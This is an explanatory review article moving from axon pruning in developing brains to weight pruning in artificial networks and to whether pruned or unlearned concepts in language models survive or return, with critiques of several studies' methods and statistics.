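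A neuron's location in the cortex also influences which branches it loses. Stanfield and O'Leary moved pieces of developing cortex from one area to another. Layer 5 neurons moved from a visual to a motor area permanently kept their axon to the spinal cord. Neurons moved the other way lost that axon, which they would normally have kept, and kept a branch to a visual centre in the midbrain that they would normally have lost. Riccomagno and Kolodkin describe this kind of pruning as genetically predetermined, but the transplants show that this can't mean a neuron's origin fixes which branches it will lose.

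Sensory input has a similar influence on the corpus callosum. Researchers have given young animals a squint, raised them in the dark, stitched their eyelids shut, removed their eyes or silenced the retina with drugs. Afterwards, the animals keep callosal connections between parts of the cortex that normally lose them.

An axon branch that is not pruned can become an ordinary connection. According to *Modelling and Refining Neuronal Circuits with Guidance Cues*, mice that lack a protein involved in the response to semaphorins keep a long infrapyramidal tract as adults, and its axons form mature synapses.

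The opportunity to prune can also pass, so a temporary disturbance can permanently affect which branches an animal has. In newborn mice, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes can see, and help eliminate misplaced axons in the midbrain. Mice that lack these waves in their first week keep many of the misplaced axons into adulthood, even though later waves and then vision provide similar patterns of activity.

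None of these experiments shows that an adult neuron can recover a branch it has lost. In adult mice without Otx1, neurons in the visual cortex still have axons to the spinal cord because those axons were never pruned.

### What limits regrowth

Reversing a loss requires new growth, and neurons become worse at this as they mature. Kumamoto, Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental downregulation of LIS1 expression limits axonal extension and allows axon pruning*, traced part of the decline to the protein LIS1. They grew sensory neurons in dishes from mice 3 and 15 days after birth. The older neurons grew much less axon and produced less LIS1. Neurons from 3-day-old mice with only one working copy of the LIS1 gene grew about as poorly as normal neurons from 15-day-old mice. Adding LIS1 increased growth at both ages. Cortical neurons also grew less and had less LIS1 as they matured.

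LIS1 regulates a motor protein that carries material from the tip of the axon back towards the cell body. When LIS1 was scarce, the active form of an enzyme called GSK-3β accumulated at the tip. Kumamoto and colleagues suggest that the enzyme limits growth by disrupting the axon's internal skeleton there.

They then tested whether the fall in LIS1 also matters for pruning. They studied the part of the fornix, a large tract deep in the brain, that extends into the midbrain in young mice and later disappears. Other mammals, including cats and African elephants, keep this extension as adults. In control mice, the extension was present 15 days after birth, much reduced by day 18 and absent by day 21. When the researchers added extra LIS1 genes to the neurons before birth, a substantial part of the extension remained on day 21. Reducing a protein that represses LIS1 had a similar effect, and increasing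 that protein made the extension disappear early.

This experiment also tested prevention, because the neurons had extra LIS1 before the branch was due to disappear. Day 21 was the last age examined, so the treatment may only have delayed the loss. A test of reversal would have to raise LIS1 after the branch had disappeared and then look for a new one.

Kumamoto and colleagues came closest to such a test with an injured nerve. They cut the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg, in four-week-old mice and gave some of them a drug that slows the breakdown of LIS1. A month later, the treated mice had more regrown fibres with a myelin sheath, and they also recovered their walking ability faster. The drug still helped when treatment began a week after the cut, when the early phase of degeneration was over. This suggests the drug promoted new growth and did not merely speed up the removal of debris.

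The drug works by inhibiting calpains, enzymes that also break down other proteins, so the benefit may not come from LIS1 alone. Axons in the limbs also regrow more readily than those in the brain and spinal cord, where the capacity for repair declines with age. Recovery in a cut leg nerve is therefore weak evidence that an adult cortical neuron could regrow a branch it lost in infancy.

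## What does pruning take out of an artificial network, and what does it leave?

A cut nerve takes weeks to regrow, but a weight deleted from an artificial network may start to recover at the next training step or may never recover, depending on how the engineer deleted it.

Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask. If w is the list of weights and m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, the pruned network uses

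w′ = m ⊙ w,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight with a mask entry of 1 keeps its value, and a weight with an entry of 0 stops contributing to the output. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The most common way to choose them, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.

Engineers can delete single weights scattered through the network or whole neurons. In image networks, the larger unit is usually a channel, a group of weights that detects one feature anywhere in the image. In *Pruning Tutorial*, a guide to the software library PyTorch, Paganini randomly deletes 30 percent of the weights in one small layer and then deletes three of its six channels.

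### Where the old values go

When PyTorch first prunes a layer, it keeps the original weights under another name, stores the mask beside them and multiplies the two whenever the network runs. A saved copy of the model contains both. A weight pruned this way is fully dormant. It has no effect on the output, but its old value is still in the file, and anyone who deletes the mask gets it back. The gradient on the stored value is zero because it includes the mask entry, which is zero, as a factor.

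A separate command makes the pruning permanent. According to its documentation page, PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.prune.remove*, the command deletes the stored originals and the mask but does not undo the pruning. Each pruned weight becomes an ordinary weight equal to zero, and later training can change it because the mask no longer holds it there. An engineer who wants to destroy the old value and also prevent regrowth has to discard the originals and keep applying a mask.

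### A worked example

If a unit has the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 2, its output is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9, which in this example is also the correct answer. Pruning the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes deletes −0.1 and 0.3, and the output falls to 1.5.

Suppose the loss is L = ½(y − 1.9)², where y is the output. The gradient on each weight is the error, y − 1.9, times the input to that weight. The error is −0.4 and both deleted weights have an input of 2, so the gradient on each is −0.8, even though the weights themselves are zero. With a step size of 0.05, one training step moves both weights from 0 to 0.04. If their inputs had been zero, the weights would have stayed at 0.

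If training continues until the error disappears, the result depends on whether the mask is still in force:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Just after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Retrained without the mask | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Retrained with the mask | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.9 |

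Without the mask, the deleted weights grow back, but to different values, and one of them changes sign. With the mask, the two remaining weights grow to compensate. In both cases the network recovers its output without recovering its old weights. However, many combinations of weights fit a single example. Training on many varied examples would allow fewer combinations and might bring the weights closer to their old values.

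### When a neuron cannot recover

Suppose this unit is a neuron in a larger network and has a ReLU, a function that passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies the neuron's activation, h, by an outgoing weight, v. If an engineer sets v to zero but leaves the incoming weights at 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0, h is 1.5. If the error at the network's output is again −0.4, the gradient on v is −0.4 × 1.5 = −0.6, and the next step raises v to 0.03. Once v is no longer zero, the incoming weights receive gradients again.

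The outcome is different if the engineer zeroes all the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron that has no bias (a constant that many neurons add to their sum). The neuron's activation h is then 0 for every input, so the gradient on v, which is the error times h, is 0. The gradient on each incoming weight is also 0 because it has v as a factor. No training example can move these weights away from 0.

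Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Stochastic Collapse* for any activation function that turns 0 into 0, which includes ReLU and most of its modern alternatives. Their proof covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of training, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. It holds for every learning rate and every choice of training examples, provided the bias is also zero. A positive bias would make h a positive constant, and v could regrow. An optimiser that carries over momentum from before the pruning could still move the weights, and an engineer could give them new random values.

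Ordinary training cannot bring a fully zeroed neuron back into use, so the neuron is not dormant, even though it still takes up space in the file. Networks can also lose neurons without pruning. Chen and colleagues show that randomness in the training batches can pull all of a neuron's weights towards zero, and that a higher learning rate strengthens this effect.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) uses "dead" more loosely, for a neuron that becomes inactive during training and then outputs zero on every training example. The neuron's incoming weights receive little or no gradient, so it rarely recovers. But it is closer to dormant than a neuron with no weights left, because its incoming weights need not be zero and an unfamiliar input could still activate it.

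### Regrowth as a training method

Some researchers let deleted weights return on purpose. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) start with a sparse network and update its mask regularly, usually every 100 training steps. Each update deletes the smallest active weights and activates the absent ones with the largest gradients. The new weights start at zero, so they don't affect the output until training changes them.

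Evci and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 90 percent sparsity. A network with a fixed random mask classified 65.8 percent of the test images correctly. Regrowing connections at random raised this to 69.6 percent, and regrowing them where the gradient was largest raised it to 72.0 percent. The gradient at an empty position is therefore a useful guide to where a new connection would help.

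In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) reactivate pruned weights at random each time they add new training images, because a weight that was useless for the old images may matter for the new ones. The reactivated weights return to the values they had before any training, so the network reuses their positions without recovering anything the deleted weights had learned.

### What the remaining weights and the zeros retain

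A fact such as Hanna Orbeck's birth city is spread over many weights, so the weights that remain after permanent pruning may still encode it. Magnitude pruning in particular is meant to preserve what a network can do.

The positions of the zeros can also hold information about the training data. This is easiest to see in iterative magnitude pruning, which works as follows:

1. Train the network from random starting weights.
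2. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically the smallest 20 percent.
3. Return the other weights to their starting values and repeat.

Four rounds give a sparsity of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. Just after a reset, every remaining weight has the random value it had before training. Evci and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which networks in this state did better than chance before any further training, so the mask alone had captured something about the task.

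A mask at 60 percent sparsity could in principle store at most 0.97 bits per weight, but much of the pattern may reflect chance events in training. A mask that helps with a task also need not reveal anything about one person's data. Still, zeros can carry information. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that pruned image generators can retain traces of the erased concept.

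### Un-pruning

If the mask depends on the training data, unlearning only the remaining weights leaves part of the forget set's influence in place. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, try to remove that part as well. Their standard of comparison is a never-taught model that they prune in the same way, and un-pruning is a cheaper way to approximate it:

1. Give all the pruned weights non-zero values, either their original starting values or new random ones.
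2. Run an existing unlearning algorithm on the full network.
3. Restore a small share of the pruned positions to the mask, choosing those whose weights are now largest, and set the rest back to zero.
4. Repeat these steps several times, so that the network gradually becomes less sparse.
5. Prune the smallest weights until the network is back at its original sparsity.

If a network is 60 percent sparse, four rounds that each restore 5 percent of the weights would lower its sparsity to 40 percent before the last step returns it to 60. The original starting values worked better than random ones.

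Xiao and colleagues include the first step because they found that most unlearning algorithms leave zeroed weights unchanged. Gradient descent can change zeroed weights, as the worked example shows, unless a mask is in force or the whole neuron is zero. Even where single weights can regrow, a short unlearning run may leave them so small that the final pruning deletes them again.

### Does the deleted data affect the mask?

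The case for un-pruning rests largely on one comparison. Xiao and colleagues pruned an image classifier called ResNet-18 to 60 percent sparsity, once after training on all the data and once after training without 5 percent of it. They report that the pruned positions overlapped by only about 58 percent and conclude that pruning depends on the data.

But two masks that have nothing to do with each other also overlap. If each prunes 60 percent of the weights at random, 60 percent of the positions that one prunes will be pruned in the other as well. The chance figure is higher still if both masks prune some layers more heavily than others. Xiao and colleagues do not define the 58 percent, and its meaning depends on the definition:

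| Possible definition of overlap | Expected by chance at 60% sparsity |
|---|---|
| Share of one mask's pruned positions that the other also prunes | 60% |
| Positions pruned in both masks, as a share of those pruned in either | 43% |
| Positions where the masks agree, whether pruned or kept | 52% |
| Positions kept in both masks, as a share of those kept in either | 25% |

The first definition is the most natural reading of "overlap of pruned indexes", and under it the two masks are no more alike than random ones. Under the second, they share about 73 percent of their pruned positions, which is clearly more than chance.

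The formulas that Xiao and colleagues give later don't settle the matter. One divides the number of weights kept in both masks by the number of all weights, so the result cannot exceed 40 percent at this sparsity. They also report 64 percent for one network at 41 percent sparsity, where the formula's maximum is 59 percent.

Even with a clear definition, a low overlap is evidence about the deleted data only if masks overlap more when no data is deleted. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained and pruned a network five times from each of five sets of starting weights. They used the same data each time and varied only the randomness of training, such as which examples appeared together in a batch. When they pruned half the weights, any two masks from the same starting weights shared about 50 percent of their positions, as chance predicts, so random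 variation in training was enough to make the masks look unrelated.

Xiao and colleagues give no such control. They list a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and report no error bars. They kept all other settings the same, but using the same seed doesn't isolate the effect of the deleted images. Removing 5 percent of a dataset also changes which remaining images appear together in each batch, and so changes the whole course of training.

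The results of Tscheschner and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared six ways of choosing which images to add to a training set. With the same seed and initial images, all six runs produced identical masks, but the masks diverged sharply once the runs added different images. At 95 percent sparsity, two random masks would share about 2.6 percent of the positions kept by either. The observed overlap was roughly ten times as high. Tscheschner and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core of important weights, though some of the similarity may come from the first mask, which all six runs shared.

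So changing the data changes the mask, but these experiments don't show whether the change reflects the content of the data or only the disturbance to training. When Grosse and Backes held part of the randomness constant, masks overlapped more than expected by chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. A high overlap can therefore come from shared random choices as well as shared data.

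A proper control should also use the same starting weights throughout, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights moves the zeros but leaves the network's output unchanged. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that a mask from one network worked poorly in a network with different starting weights. It worked better after they matched the neurons of the two networks by their activations and rearranged the mask accordingly. So raw overlap is a poor measure of how similar two masks are when they come from different starting weights.

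A convincing test would train many networks from the same starting weights, half on the full data and half without the forget set, and vary the order of the examples in both groups. If masks were more alike within each group than between groups, the deleted data would have had a detectable effect on them. The 58 percent figure comes from a single pair of networks, so it cannot show this.

### How well un-pruning works

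Xiao and colleagues report that un-pruning brings a network closer to one trained and pruned again without the deleted data. They tested un-pruning with six unlearning algorithms and measured the distance between the network's weight distribution and the retrained network's, where 0 is a perfect match. At 60 percent sparsity, the original network scored 19.68. The best algorithm reduced this to 16.85, but the other five barely changed it, scoring between 19.32 and 19.68. The researchers report no baseline distance between two networks retrained with different seeds.

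They also tried to reconstruct training images from the networks, and the reconstructions were less accurate after un-pruning. They do not report separate results for the deleted images, so the loss of accuracy may not be specific to those images. Un-pruning is faster than training and pruning again. At 60 percent sparsity, it took between 48 seconds and half an hour, compared with almost three and a half hours.

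A developer who expects deletion requests can avoid the problem by choosing a mask that does not depend on the data. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) recommends pruning methods that depend as little as possible on the forget set, and rejects iterative magnitude pruning for this purpose. One alternative, SynFlow, chooses the mask before training and without using any data, so the positions of the zeros cannot contain information about a training example. The remaining weights can still contain such information and would need unlearning in the usual way. The loss in accuracy can be small. In one of Tscheschner and colleagues' tests, a network pruned to 95 percent sparsity with SynFlow classified 50.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for the unpruned network.

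## Does a pruned concept come back when training resumes?

Retraining can restore an ability that pruning destroyed, even if every pruned weight stays at zero, because the remaining weights can take over. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of this on three small language models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They pruned the neurons that responded most strongly to place names, retrained the models and looked for where the concept had reappeared.

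### Pruning place names

The models were GPT-2, its compressed version DistilGPT2 (82 million weights), and DistilBERT (66 million), a compressed version of another model called BERT. Lo and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for three epochs, or passes through the data, to find names in news reports and label each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. Then they did the following:

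1. Run the model on sentences in which the place names are labelled. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation on place names and its average on other words.
2. Rank all the neurons by the size of this difference and set the weights of the top half to zero.
3. Retrain the model on the naming task for up to eight epochs.
4. Rank the neurons again to see which ones now respond to place names.

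They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's labels that are correct and recall R is the share of real names it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| F1 score | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, place names | DistilGPT2, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
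| Just after pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after pruning, then regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The same happened when Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names instead.

### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues use two measures to describe the concept's new location. One is saliency, which ranks neurons in groups of 100 by how strongly they respond to the concept, so the 100 neurons that respond most to place names score 1.0. Because this is only a ranking, some neurons will score 1.0 even in a network that has lost the concept. The F1 score is therefore better evidence that the concept returned, while saliency can at most indicate where it is.

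Similarity compares what a neuron responded to before and after. Lo and colleagues took the five words that activated it most at each time and averaged their word vectors (lists of numbers that are close together for words with related meanings). They scored the angle between the two averages on a scale from −1 to 1 and treated a score above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

They report that the concept moved from the last layers of DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 towards the middle, while in GPT-2 it spread about evenly. But pruning had deleted most of the neurons in DistilBERT's last layer, so fewer were left there to respond. The third column of this table estimates how many neurons each layer had left, assuming that all layers are the same size:

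| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons before pruning | Share of all neurons left after pruning | Share of salient neurons after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

After retraining, layers 4 to 6 have more than their share of the salient neurons, and layers 0 to 3 have less. So the remaining neurons in the later layers took up the concept more readily than those in earlier layers, and the apparent move towards the middle is largely a result of which neurons were deleted. Lo and colleagues describe their percentages as already adjusted for pruned neurons, and if they are, this comparison does not hold. However, their results for people's names agree with it. Mean saliency for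 names after retraining was still highest in the last layer, at 0.872, compared with 0.759 in layer 3.

The evidence that the concept moved is even weaker for DistilGPT2, because the paper gives the share of the unpruned model's salient neurons in the last layer as 26 percent in one table and 7 percent in another.

Lo and colleagues also suggest that neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept if they had responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs of retraining it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back among its top five words, so the neuron had combined an old concept with a related new one. But another neuron that became highly salient had responded to "106", "Homer", "39", "Says" and "57" before pruning, and afterwards to "Aires",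 "Lumpur" and "Hampshire". In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 for similarity whether or not they had become salient, so similarity did not predict which neurons would become salient. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

### Had the concept survived?

The experiment cannot show whether place names had survived somewhere in the network and retraining only made them accessible again, because the model could have relearned them from the retraining data. The training portion of the dataset contains 7,140 place names, so two epochs gave the model more than 14,000 labelled examples. The recovery was not obviously fast either, since the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs. Judging its speed would require a comparison with a network that had never learned place names, and Lo and colleagues did not train one.

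Pruning also left DistilBERT unable to label people or organisations, as its F1 score of 0.034 for all names shows. Deleting half of all neurons had broken the network's general ability to do the task, and retraining may mostly have restored that ability. Lo and colleagues do not say whether they kept the mask on during retraining, so some pruned weights may also have grown back.

DistilGPT2 scored higher after retraining than it had before pruning, 0.507 compared with 0.434. Three epochs before pruning had evidently not been enough to train it fully, so part of its "recovery" was just further training on the task. Training an unpruned copy for another eight epochs would have shown how much of the recovery came from that.

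The random pruning results also cast doubt on whether the concept was located in the pruned neurons at all. Deleting random neurons roughly halved DistilGPT2's score, while deleting the same number of concept neurons lowered it by only 11 percent. If the concept neurons mattered most for recognising names, deleting them should have done more harm than deleting random ones. Targeting was more successful in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), where switching off selected groups amounting to less than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons significantly impaired its ability to classify news articles, while switching off 15 percent at random made little difference.

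The random result may be due to damage to layer 0, which every later layer depends on, rather than to anything about place names. Only 1 percent of DistilGPT2's salient neurons were in layer 0, so concept pruning deleted less than 4 percent of that layer, while random pruning would have deleted about half. A fairer control would delete as many random neurons from each layer as concept pruning did. The scores also cover all names, so concept pruning may have harmed the recognition of places more than the 11 percent drop suggests. Still, the model kept 89 percent of its score without its supposed concept neurons, so much of what it needs is probably in other neurons.

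### Three sources of recovery

A pruned concept may come back from copies in neurons that were not pruned. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that disabling one neuron in a small language model that distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words barely changed the predictions. Removing the same distinction from the combined output of all the neurons in its layer did 148 times as much harm as removing a random pattern of the same size. Ranking neurons individually can easily miss such copies.

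A network may also relearn a concept quickly because it has related features that make the concept easy to learn. A network that has lost place names may still recognise capital letters, people's names and phrases such as "flew to", and a few examples may be enough to teach it about places again. In this case the old knowledge of places contributes nothing, and a network with the same features that had never been taught about places would learn just as quickly.

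The last source is the new data, because any network that can still be trained will learn to label place names from enough labelled examples.

All three may contribute to the same recovery, and separating them requires several comparisons. Researchers could train one network normally and another on data without place names, then prune the same neurons from both. They could then retrain one copy of each network on text without place names and another copy on text that includes them.

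- If only the normally trained network regains place names from text that lacks them, some of its old knowledge survived.
- If neither does, but both learn equally fast once place names are included, there is no sign that surviving copies helped.
- A third network that also lacks the related features would then show how much those features speed up learning.

For DistilBERT, the never-taught network would need its own general training from scratch, because the model's original training text covered many places before Lo and colleagues fine-tuned it. Recovery also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that sentences of the same form about different people or things could bring back forgotten answers when sentences on the same topic in another form did not. In contrast, *BLUR* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, found more recovery from texts that overlapped more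 with the forgotten material. A concept's failure to return after retraining on one text therefore doesn't show that nothing of it survived.

### Experiments that separate the sources

Nobody appears to have run all the comparisons on a concept pruned from an ordinary language model, but more recent experiments include some of them.

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ruled out new data as an explanation. They trained image classifiers, made them unlearn 500 unusual images with various methods, and then fine-tuned them only on other images. In the main experiment, the 500 images were all of aeroplanes. With several of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. A network retrained from scratch without those images stayed at about 50 percent under the same fine-tuning. It had seen the same other aeroplanes,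 so features learned from them cannot explain the difference. The unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten images.

By contrast, the never-taught network classified almost all typical aeroplane images correctly without any relearning, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from the other aeroplane images in its training data. If Siddiqui and colleagues had tested only typical images, they could not have distinguished knowledge that survived unlearning from features learned from similar images. However, the largest recoveries followed unlearning methods that adjusted weights without deleting them, so the result may not apply to pruning.

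Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did not need a never-taught language model for comparison because they used facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest, where it recovered at least 88 percent of its original accuracy. Like Siddiqui and colleagues, they tested unlearning rather than pruning. Zhang and colleagues worked with pruned image generators and brought back erased objects without new training data, using information in the remaining weights.

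Not every test finds surviving knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a language model that was retrained on some of the facts it had forgotten and recovered little else, although other fine-tuning did restore some of its knowledge. In *UNO* (2025), image generators were trained on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. Unlearned generators of handwritten digits then produced the forgotten digit less often than a never-taught generator given the same training, while unlearned generators of faces produced the forgotten attribute more often than their never-taught counterpart. Each generator result comes from a single run. Without the never-taught generators for comparison, both results could have been mistaken for ordinary relearning.

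Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, come closest to separating all three sources, though their models forgot because the training data changed, not because of pruning. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then on another until the models could no longer recognise the first. When retrained on the first language, these models needed about 14 percent fewer steps than models never trained on it. They also relearned it faster than models first trained on a related language, so related features cannot fully explain the advantage. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the language removed much or all of the advantage. Because the saving was only about 14 percent, most of the recovery was ordinary learning from new data.

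When a model forgets a concept without having any parts removed, the concept's old location can also remain available. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) used sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Rebecca". Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, copy the right name to the end. They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers until these heads stopped copying the name, then retrained it on correct ones, and the same heads began copying it again. This too could be new learning, because the retraining data contained the task and there was no comparison with a model that had never been taught it, but it happened in the original location.

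*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows what happens when the pruned part does contain the concept. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For some other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

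The researchers then retrained the pruned model on a mixture of biology and other text. It took 350 steps to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything. A model that had never seen the biology articles took 325 steps, and one that had also never seen articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment took 350. A model made to unlearn biology with RMU, which scrambles activations and deletes nothing, took only 50. By this measure, the pruned model relearned biology no faster than models that had never seen the articles.

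Even the models that had never been taught biology learned it from less text than the original training had used. The 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, compared with about 137 million in the full Wikipedia data. The training conditions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a network can regain a subject quickly even if none of its earlier knowledge remains.

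## How can one tell removal from suppression in an unlearned model?

Shilov and colleagues could judge what their pruned model had lost because they had also trained models that never saw the biology articles. Researchers also test unlearned models by asking them questions, looking for the forgotten answer in their activations, comparing their internals with those of a retrained model, or copying internal features back in. According to Kaleem, nobody had checked the usual internal tests on models for which the right verdict was known in advance, and he designed his experiment to do this.

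### Models whose state is known

Besides the 48 people to be forgotten and the 60 to be kept, Kaleem's 156 invented people include 48 controls, whom no model was taught about. His two language models were GPT-2 Small (124 million weights, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million weights, 28 layers), and he made three kinds of reference model from each:

- **Present:** the model learned all 108 birth cities and has unlearned none.
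- **Never-taught:** the model had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- **Suppressed:** NPO could change only the top of the present model, either the last layer or the last three in GPT-2 and either the last layer or the last seven in Qwen3. The facts stay encoded in the frozen layers below.

A test can show that a fact has been removed only if it can distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught ones. Kaleem then applied NPO, gradient difference and RMU to the present models in the usual way and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

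Unlearning usually does some general damage, so Kaleem compared models only at similar levels of forgetting and damage. A model could name at most 15 percent of the cities it was meant to forget and had to keep at least 80 percent of its accuracy on the others. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 20 percent. Gradient difference never met all three conditions, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to allow a 35 percent rise in perplexity to include all three runs. His findings about real methods therefore rest on only a few models.

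Each test gives every forgotten person a score, such as the share of questions about that person that the model answers correctly. Kaleem compares the scores of two models using the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The calculation pairs each of the 48 scores from the unlearned model with each of the 48 from the never-taught model, which makes 2,304 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unlearned model has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the unlearned model names the right city for 7 people and the never-taught model does so for 2, the AUROC is 0.55.

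A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value near 0 means the unlearned model almost always scores lower, so it separates the two models as well as a value near 1 does. With only 48 people per model, chance can move the result by about 0.1 in either direction.

### Questions and paraphrases

Neither the original questions nor paraphrases of them could separate the suppressed models from the never-taught ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). The selection rule largely guaranteed this result for the original questions, because it admitted only models that got few of the forgotten cities right. The result for the paraphrases is more informative, because they played no part in the selection.

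Paraphrases can reveal more if researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead of only checking the model's first choice. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small language models from five families and produced 820 unlearned versions. Some of these matched a retrained model on the wordings used during training and unlearning, but on new wordings their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than the never-taught level. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7. The lower loss means that these models gave the right answer more probability than if they had never learned it, so they had kept some of the knowledge.

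Rewording can also weaken a test. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 measures on 30 models trained with a forget set and 30 trained without it. The probability of the answer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 under the original wording and 0.71 under a paraphrase. Even before any unlearning, a model may have learned a fact in one wording and be unable to give it in another.

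No list of questions can rule out suppression, because a model can encode information in a way that has no effect on its output. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this for a simple case. An image classifier typically ends by multiplying its last activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to give each class a score. If z is a change for which Wz = 0, then

W(h + z) = Wh,

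so adding z to the activations leaves every score the same. ResNet-18, the classifier in their main experiments, has 512 activations at this point and only ten scores for a ten-class task, so there are at least 502 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting the output. A model could mark every forgotten image along one of them and still give exactly the same answers as a retrained model.

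### Looking for the answer in the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To find out whether a layer encodes birth cities, Kaleem recorded its activations at the end of prompts such as "Hanna Orbeck was born in the city of" and trained the probe to predict the city from them. He always tested the probe on people it had not been trained on, so it couldn't simply memorise that Hanna Orbeck goes with Lisbon. It had to learn the activation pattern for "Lisbon" from prompts about other people and recognise it in the prompt about her.

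The logit lens needs no training. It passes the activations of a middle layer straight to the model's output step, skipping the layers in between, to get a probability for every token at that depth. If "Lisbon" is likely in the middle of the network and very unlikely at the end, the later layers are suppressing it.

Both tests distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 for the probes and 0.88 to 1.00 for the logit lens. Below the layers that NPO had changed, the logit lens necessarily gave identical results for the suppressed and present models. The answer disappeared only in the changed layers. When Kaleem compared never-taught models with each other, both tests gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56, so differences between training runs cannot explain the result.

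Each test can miss some kinds of stored information. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it can miss a fact that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The logit lens finds only information already in the form that the output step uses, so it can miss a city that a layer encodes in another form and later layers convert.

A more powerful decoder can find information that a simple one misses. Earlier evaluations trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice questions from a model's activations, and on that test models unlearned with RMU appeared to have forgotten the material. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out the answer, and these decoders recovered a lot of the forgotten material. In one example, a model unlearned with another method, NPO, gave the year of a party as 2004, while the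 decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

A decoder may learn the answers from its own training instead of reading them from the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained theirs on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest, which prevents simple memorisation. But questions about the same news story may share clues, and a decoder can learn which kinds of answer are common. Running it on a model that was never taught the forget set would show how much it can get right without forgotten knowledge.

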